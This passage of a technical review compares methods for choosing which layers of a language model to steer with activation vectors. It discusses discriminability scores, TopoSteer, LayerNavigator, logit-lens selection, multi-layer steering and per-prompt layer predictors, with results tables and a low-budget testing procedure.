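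The experiments covered five models and six personality and attitude traits, such as conscientiousness and interest in self-improvement, using statements that the model answers with "Yes" or "No". Each trait had about 700 pairs for building the vectors and 100 more for testing. The table gives the average probability of the answer that matches the trait, with steering at one layer and a strength of 1. The last column shows a variant of TopoSteer that scales each difference to length 1 before building the tree.

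| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | D only | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 72.8% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama 8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 61.1% | 64.3% | 64.9% | 71.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 83.2% |

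Choosing by discriminability alone beat choosing a random layer in only two of the five models. In Qwen 3B, steering at the layers chosen this way was worse than not steering. LayerNavigator did better than discriminability alone in four models, so adding consistency seems to have helped.

LayerNavigator and TopoSteer performed similarly. TopoSteer was ahead in three models and behind in two, by about one point or less except in Llama 8B, where it led by 2.2. The only large gain, in Qwen 3B, came from TopoSteer's unit-length variant, which was never better than standard TopoSteer in the other models. In the two largest Qwen models, no method changed the result by as much as one point, so those models provide little basis for choosing between layer scores.

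The random baseline is also noisy. For the trait concerning alliances with other AI systems, choosing the layer at random in Llama 8B gave 89.4%, compared with 81.2% without steering and at most 86.2% for any of the scores. This was probably a lucky draw. An average over many random layers would be unlikely to do so well, because it would include early layers, where steering tends to change little. Reporting the result for every layer would give an exact average for random choice and show how close each score came to the best layer.

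### Why separability helped in one test and not in the other

Since D and d′ are so closely related, the results of Hundia and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues seem to contradict each other. But the two teams asked different questions:

| | Hundia and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Best layer in a sweep | Random layer |
| Candidate layers | 10 to 31 | Include the last layers |
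| Strength | Best of five at each layer | 1 at every layer |
| Token position | Answer letter, or one of three positions for free text | After the answer "Yes" or "No" |
| Outcome | Matching answers, or a judge's score for free text | Probability of the matching answer |

Both findings can be true, because the layer with the highest d′ might recover 83% of the attainable gain while a random layer recovers just as much. Neither study's main results include both a random layer and the best layer, so they don't show whether choosing a layer by separability works better than choosing one at random.

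The fixed strength is another likely reason for the poor results in Qwen 3B. For conscientiousness, the three layers with the highest D were 21 to 23. Steering at all three lowered the probability of the matching answer from 69.4% to 51.4% and roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how unnatural its text is. "Yes" matches the trait for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model that gave the same answer to everything would score 50%. Steering may have been too strong at these layers, and a smaller strength might have worked. In Llama 3B, steering at one layer hardly changed perplexity, so a larger strength might have helped. Tuning the strength at each layer would reduce both problems, although a strength of 1 was also the lowest that Hundia and colleagues tried.

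The choice of candidates also favoured d′, because with the first ten layers excluded, a poor ranking could matter less than in a test of the whole network. Token position is harder to assess, because Nguyen and colleagues state in one place that they read the last token of the prompt and in another that they read the activations after the answer. Both versions of a pair have the same prompt, so the activations can differ only at the later position. This makes their setup similar to the multiple-choice tests of Hundia and colleagues.

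The answer word could also distort the scores. Each pair's difference includes "Yes" minus "No" when "Yes" matches the trait, and "No" minus "Yes" when "No" does. These parts cancel in the steering vector but split the differences into two clusters, which Nguyen and colleagues found at all 32 layers of the model they examined. When they removed the "Yes" minus "No" direction, LayerNavigator's ranking moved closer to TopoSteer's for one trait and further away for the others, so the answer word doesn't explain why the two methods disagree.

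The models differ too. The closest match between the studies is Llama at about 8 billion parameters, where choosing a layer by discriminability did about as well as choosing one at random (79.7% and 80.0%). For now, the developer can use d′ to decide which layers to test first, but she shouldn't steer at the layer with the highest d′ without testing others.

### Late layers for a word, middle layers for a tone

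Choosing a layer with the logit lens almost always gives one in the last quarter of the network, but Wang and colleagues found that steering toward emotions worked best between about half and three quarters of the depth. In their main model, the lens would have led to steering at too late a layer.

Part of the reason may be that Billa scored only the next token, while Wang and colleagues scored whole replies. But scoring a single token doesn't always favour late layers. Hundia and colleagues scored a single answer letter in their multiple-choice tests, and steering Llama-3.1-8B worked best at layers 11 to 20 of 32.

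Whether the wanted word is always the same may explain this better. To turn London into Paris, a vector only has to raise the score of "Paris" by a similar amount on every prompt, and a vector added at a late layer can do that. In a multiple-choice test, the matching answer is A for some questions and B for others. A fixed vector added at the last layer shifts the balance between A and B by roughly the same amount on every question, so it can't favour the matching letter each time. Steering has to happen earlier, while the model can still combine the vector with the question.

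Some free-text results fit this account. Robertson and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-2B, the best layers for steering towards hedging and references to the Golden Gate Bridge were at the very end of the network, while the best layers for humour and sycophancy were in the middle. A few typical words are enough to mention the bridge or to hedge, but not to make a text funny.

Qwen 3B seems to be an exception. For conscientiousness, the unit-length variant of TopoSteer chose the last three of the model's 36 layers. Steering there raised the share of matching answers from 69.4% to 84.9%, even though the matching answer was "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others. The unsteered model may have favored one of these words regardless of the question, and the vector may have corrected this. Counting the "Yes" and "No" answers before and after steering would test this explanation.

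All of this remains a hypothesis, because the studies also differ in models, vectors and strengths. A direct test would steer one model with one set of vectors at every layer and score both the first token and the full reply. The vectors would cover both concepts tied to a particular word and concepts that aren't.

### A procedure for a limited budget

Suppose the developer wants cheerful replies from Gemma-2-2B, whose layers run from 0 to 25, and can't afford a full sweep. The evidence supports testing a few layers that a cheap score ranks highly, along with one that it had no part in choosing:

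1. Exclude roughly the first fifth of the layers and the last one, which leaves layers 5 to 24. Steering has worked at very early layers in a few experiments, so she should treat this as a way to save time and return to the excluded layers if the others fail.
2. Compute a steering vector at each remaining layer from activations averaged over the replies. Then compute d′ at the same layers, using replies that she held back from the vectors.
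3. Choose the three layers with the highest d′ that are at least three layers apart. Neighbouring layers usually have similar scores, so testing 14, 15 and 16 would mostly repeat one test.
4. Add a layer near the middle, such as 13, whatever its d′. If one of the three is already close to it, add a layer at about 70% of the depth instead.
5. Steer at these four layers with five strengths each, scaled to the length of the local activations, and score full replies for cheerfulness and fluency.
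6. Test the layers on either side of the winner, then run the chosen setting once on new prompts alongside a random vector.

Step 5 takes 20 runs instead of the 130 needed for all 26 layers. At four and a half minutes per run, that is an hour and a half instead of almost ten hours.

If the layer from step 4 clearly beats the three she chose by d′, the ranking hasn't helped for this concept, and she should test every third layer. She should do the same if all four layers fail, before she concludes that the vector is the problem.

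For a concept tied to a particular word, a researcher can instead rank the layers by logit-lens accuracy and include the second-to-last layer among the candidates. If she only needs to score the next token, each run takes so little compute that she may as well test every layer.

A developer who plans to steer many behaviours in one model can also test the d′ shortcut by running a full sweep for the first two or three behaviours. She then compares how much of the attainable gain she would have kept by choosing the layer with d′, using a fixed middle layer, or picking a layer at random. If the fixed layer does as well as d′, she can start from it for the remaining behaviours and skip the ranking.

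## One layer, several layers, or a different layer for each input

So far, the developer has looked for one layer to use on every prompt. She could also steer at several layers at once, or choose the layer separately for each prompt. Both can work better than one fixed layer, but the gains are easy to overestimate because steering at more layers usually makes the total change to the activations larger, and the layer that looks best for a single prompt may look best only by chance.

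### Holding the total push constant

Suppose the developer adds a vector of length a at each of K layers. If later blocks passed the vectors on unchanged, the residual stream would end up with their sum. When every pair of vectors has cosine similarity c, the length of the sum is

total = a √(K + K(K − 1)c)

For three layers, this gives:

| Length at each layer | Orthogonal vectors (c = 0) | c = 0.65 | Identical directions (c = 1) |
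|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 1/√3 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.73 |
| 1/3 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, steered two 8-billion-parameter models at up to five layers, with a strength of either 1 or 1/√K at each of the K layers. Dividing by √K keeps the total strength constant only if the vectors are orthogonal. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the vectors at the effective middle layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.65, so steering three layers at 1/√3 each gives a total about 1.5 times that of one layer at strength 1. With similar vectors, matching the single layer would take a strength of about 0.38 at each of the three.

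Matching the sums is only approximate, because later blocks change the vectors and an early shift may fade before the next injection. It is better to tune the strength separately for the single layer and for the set, with the same limit on lost fluency. If layer 16 alone at α = 2.5 gives as many cheerful replies as three layers at α = 1, and the replies are equally fluent, the extra layers only made the steering stronger.

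Wang and colleagues used the same strength at each layer whether they steered one layer or four. Steering one layer added 12% of the activation's length, while steering four added a total of roughly 24% if the vectors were orthogonal and 48% if they pointed the same way. The larger total change may therefore explain some of the stronger effect on joy with four layers. Steering four layers also had a moderate side effect, raising the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.62 to 8.39.

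Steering too strongly can ruin the text. Nelwan and Wicaksono counted the cases in which steering raised the perplexity of the model's written explanation by more than 100. Of 942 such cases, 915 came from one trait in Llama, the desire to create allies, at a strength of 1 per layer. Of those 915, 30 occurred with three layers steered, 261 with four and 624 with five. When the strength was divided by √K, the same trait and model produced at most 17 such cases, so the main cause seems to be total strength rather than the number of layers.

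### Do pairs of layers add up?

Wang and colleagues tested steering at 12 pairs of layers in Qwen2.5-Omni, drawn from early, middle and late layers. Eight pairs had a larger effect for joy than their two single-layer effects added together, and seven did for anger. The strongest pairs combined middle layers, such as 14 and 18 or 18 and 22. For sadness, six of the 12 pairs had a smaller effect than the best single layer.

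The counts for joy and anger are weak evidence that layers reinforce each other. If each pair had an even chance of being more than additive, at least eight of 12 pairs would be more than additive about 19% of the time, and at least seven about 39% of the time. The result for sadness is based on a different standard, since a pair of weak layers can be more than additive and still do worse than one good layer.

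Steering at two layers can also look more than additive because equal changes in log-odds don't produce equal changes in probability. Suppose steering at either layer raises the log-odds of a joyful reply by 1. Starting from 5%, steering at one layer gives 12.5% and steering at both gives 28%. The pair adds 23 percentage points, more than twice the 7.5 that each layer adds alone. Starting from 77%, one layer gives 90% and both give 96%, so the same pair looks less than additive. Doubling the strength at one layer could produce the same pattern, so researchers need to compare the pair with that.

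Nelwan and Wicaksono found almost no reinforcement between layers. For their pairs, it changed the probability by a few thousandths, about a hundredth of a typical single-layer effect. They attribute this to neighbouring layers having similar vectors, which makes the layers partly interchangeable.

They also searched all 4,960 sets of three layers for each prompt, using the correct answer to score each set. Among prompts with room for improvement, the best set included one of the first three layers, where steering did nothing, for a third of the prompts in Llama and 61% in the other model, Aya-Expanse-8B. Adding such a layer to the best pair improved the result by 0.02 points in Llama and 0.15 in Aya, so these prompts gained almost nothing from a third layer. A useful third layer from the middle added 8.0 and 7.3 points.

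Searching for the best set of three layers brought little benefit. Combining the three layers with the largest individual effects came within about 2.6 percentage points of the best set for every trait and model. A developer can therefore add layers in order of their individual effects instead of testing all 2,600 sets of three in Gemma-2-2B.

### Injecting at once or one layer at a time

Researchers usually compute all the steering vectors on the unsteered model and add them together. But once the first vector is in place, the activations at later layers change, and the vectors computed for those layers may no longer fit. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also tested a sequential procedure:

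1. Compute a vector and a score for every layer of the unsteered model, and steer at the layer with the highest score.
2. Run all the examples again with that injection in place.
3. Recompute the vectors and scores, and add the new vector at the best layer not yet used.
4. Repeat until K layers are steered.

This takes K passes over the examples instead of one. There is a reason to expect only small changes in the vectors, because the model receives the same injection for both examples in a pair. If the injection shifted both activations at a later layer by s, the shift would cancel:

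(h⁺ + s) − (h⁻ + s) = h⁺ − h⁻

The vector changes only if the blocks in between respond differently to the two examples. It can't change at layers before the injection.

The table shows the average probability of the answer that matches the trait, over six traits, with TopoSteer choosing the layers:

| Model | Unsteered | One layer | Two, at once | Two, sequential | Three, at once | Three, sequential |
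|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7% | 72.8% | 81.4% | 80.4% | 80.5% | 78.1% |
| Llama 8B | 77.6% | 83.4% | 84.3% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3% | 64.9% | 60.9% | 61.6% | 61.1% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.7% | 83.3% |

Sequential steering did slightly worse in eight of the ten comparisons. When LayerNavigator chose the layers, sequential steering did better in six of ten, so neither procedure has a consistent advantage. The sequential procedure can also choose different layers, so these results don't isolate the effect of recomputing the vectors.

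Steering a second layer raised Llama 3B's score a lot, but adding a third lowered it. The drops for individual traits are much larger. For conscientiousness in Qwen 3B, steering layer 23 raised the score from 69.4% to 73.6%, but adding layer 22 lowered it to 62.3%, and adding layer 21 as well lowered it to 51.6%.

Perplexity nearly doubled in that case, but a fluency check won't always detect the problem. For self-improvement in Llama 3B, steering at one layer chosen by LayerNavigator raised the score from 71.0% to 76.0%, and adding a second raised it to 82.0%, but adding a third lowered it to 64.2%. Perplexity rose only from 25.1 without steering to 25.6 with three layers. Because the strength stayed at 1 for every layer, the total steering strength grew with each added layer.

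### Predicting a layer from the prompt

The best layer can differ between prompts because the blocks after it are nonlinear. If they were linear, adding the same vector at the same layer would change the output scores by the same amount on every prompt. *Where to Steer*, from April 2026, demonstrates this variation with a tiny constructed model. The model's second layer sets negative numbers to zero, which removes part of a change made at the first layer for some inputs. On one input, steering at layer 1 raises the wanted behaviour from 1 to 3, while steering at layer 2 lowers it to 0. On another, steering at layer 1 lowers the behaviour from 1 to 0, while steering at layer 2 raises it to 6.

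The paper then trains a predictor to choose the layer. It uses 13 behaviours with 1,000 two-choice questions each, and two main models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each behaviour, 400 questions are for training, 100 for validation and 500 for testing. To label a training question, the researchers steer at every layer with seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they compute

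m = log p(matching answer) − log p(other answer)

and fit a straight line to m against α. The slope, or steerability, measures how strongly the answer responds to steering, and the layer with the steepest slope becomes the label. A slope of 1.5 means that raising α by 1 multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 4.5.

A text-embedding model turns each question into a vector, and a small neural network learns to predict the label from it. For a new prompt, the system predicts a layer and adds that layer's difference of means. The baseline uses the single layer with the highest average slope for the behaviour. To test the predictor on shifted inputs, the researchers added a sentence for or against the behaviour, such as "You subscribe to the moral philosophy of deontology", without retraining. These are the average slopes:

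| Test prompts | Llama, fixed layer | Llama, predicted layer | Qwen, fixed layer | Qwen, predicted layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same form as in training | 1.26 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.68 |
| System prompt favours the behaviour | 1.42 | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.69 |
| System prompt opposes it | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.14 | 1.47 |
| User prompt favours it | 1.14 | 1.67 | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| User prompt opposes it | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 1.15 |

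On unshifted prompts, the predicted layer improved the slope by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen. The share of questions that steering moved in the right direction rose from 75% to 85% in Llama and from 83% to 85% in Qwen. The gains held on the shifted prompts, but the shifts were mild, adding one sentence to the same kind of question. These results don't show that a predictor trained on one behaviour works for another.

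*Where to Steer* also reports gains on two sets of longer answers, one for truthfulness and one for safety. The predictors chose the labelled layer only 40% to 45% of the time, but a near-best layer can still beat the fixed one. The slope on these sets is calculated from the probabilities of two prewritten answers, so it doesn't measure how truthful or safe the model's own replies become. The truthfulness averages for the difference of means are identical for the two models (0.715 with a fixed layer and 0.830 with a predicted one), which suggests a copying error.

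Steering at the two highest-ranked layers with the difference of means raised the slope further on the two-choice questions. But the slope is the change per unit of α, and with two layers each unit adds two vectors, so the slope could rise just because the total push is larger.

### What the labels cost

Labelling 400 questions at seven strengths across Llama's 32 layers takes about 90,000 short runs per behaviour. *Where to Steer* does not count this as extra computation because finding the best fixed layer also requires a sweep. But a developer can choose a fixed layer with 50 or 100 prompts, whereas training a predictor requires a label for every training prompt.

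The difference is larger for free text. Suppose the developer labels 400 prompts by testing 20 layers at one strength, with five replies each. At 2.7 seconds per reply, including the judge, those 40,000 replies take 30 hours. Training the predictor then takes less than a minute, and using it adds less than a second per prompt. The main experiments used an OpenAI embedding model that is available only as an online service. An open model gave slightly smaller gains.

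### When the best layer for a prompt is noise

Choosing the best layer for each prompt after seeing the results can never do worse than using one layer for all of them. If e(x, l) is the effect on prompt x of steering at layer l, then

average over x of max_l e(x, l) ≥ max_l of the average over x of e(x, l)

A gap between the two sides therefore doesn't show that the layer is predictable. In *Where to Steer*, choosing each question's best layer after seeing the results improved the slope by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, far more than the predictor did.

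With free text, much of the gap can be noise. Suppose all 26 layers work equally well on a prompt, and the judge's score out of 100 has a standard deviation of 15 between replies. If the developer generates one reply per layer, the best of the 26 will score about 30 points above the average. If she instead averages over 100 prompts to choose one fixed layer, the same noise raises the best score by only about 3 points. Two-choice probabilities don't have this sampling noise, but the best layer for a question may still depend on how the question happens to be worded.

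Nelwan and Wicaksono tried to rule out this kind of selection effect by steering each prompt at layers that were best for another prompt with the same answer. Each prompt's own layers worked better for all traits in both models. If each prompt's own layers came from the exhaustive search, this result was guaranteed, because the search had already picked the highest-scoring set of layers for that prompt.

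Their predictor is a better test, since it chooses layers for new prompts without seeing the answer. It ranks all 32 layers from an embedding of the prompt. The fixed alternative uses the layers with the highest average effects on the test prompts themselves. The averages for Llama over six traits are:

| Layers steered | Same layers for every prompt | Layers predicted for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
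| None | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| 1 | 85.3% | 87.0% |
| 2 | 86.4% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 81.9% | about 94% |

The one-layer comparison is the cleanest because the fixed layer is the best one for those prompts. Predicting the layer gained 1.7 points over that fixed layer. The gaps for two and three layers are larger partly because the fixed set is poor, since layers that work well separately can steer too strongly when combined. For the desire to create allies, for example, LayerNavigator's three fixed layers reached 92.0%, compared with 80.6% for this set. In Aya, the fixed and predicted layers differed by less than one point on average with one, two or three steered layers.

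The predictor may also have learned which answer to favour, since steering at some layers may push toward "Yes" whatever the question. A predictor trained on the correct answers could choose those layers when "Yes" is correct and different ones when "No" is. To test this, researchers could use two fixed sets of layers, one for each answer. If that recovered most of the gain, the method would help little with steering toward cheerfulness, where the wanted direction is always the same.

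Nelwan and Wicaksono reduce side effects by also choosing the number of layers for each prompt. Their method adds layers in the predicted order, runs a short test after each one, and stops when the result no longer improves or the model stops giving a usable answer. It steered an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. In Llama, perplexity rose by an average of 5.6, compared with 9.4 when always steering three layers, and the method kept nearly all of the steering effect. It needs a classifier to predict which answer matches the trait, and a developer working with free text would need another way to score short stretches of it.

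Nguyen and colleagues tested this method on their own five models. It averaged 81.3%, versus 78.9% for TopoSteer's fixed layers, and took 15.9 minutes instead of 8.4. The largest gain was on Qwen 3B, from 62.3% to 68.6%. But the unit-length variant of TopoSteer, which also uses fixed layers, averaged 76.4% on that model. A better fixed choice can therefore improve results more than choosing separately for each prompt.

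### Evidence that would justify each step

The developer should start with one layer at its best strength. Each more complex method needs its own test on new prompts:

- **Several layers:** They should produce more cheerful replies than the best single layer, with both tuned under the same fluency limit. She should also check each added layer's effect on cheerfulness, since a drop may not show up in fluency.
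- **Recomputed vectors:** She can compare the vectors at the later layers before and after the first injection. If their directions and lengths barely change, recomputing them is pointless. If they do change, she should test the old and new vectors at the same layers.
- **A layer for each prompt:** Before training a predictor, she can generate several replies per layer for a few dozen prompts, choose each prompt's layer from half of the replies and score it on the other half. If the advantage over the fixed layer disappears, there is nothing useful to predict.

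A trained predictor needs one more control, in which the developer shuffles its layer choices among the prompts. This uses each layer as often as before but no longer matches it to the prompt. If steering works as well with the shuffled layers, the gain doesn't come from choosing the right layer for each prompt.

She should also compare the predictor with other ways of adapting to the prompt. *Where to Steer* tested a method that computes a new steering vector for each prompt and adds it at a fixed layer. On these questions, this method helped more than changing only the layer, with average slopes of 2.10 in Llama and 1.89 in Qwen, compared with 1.50 and 1.68. Predicting the layer as well raised the slopes to 2.36 and 2.07.
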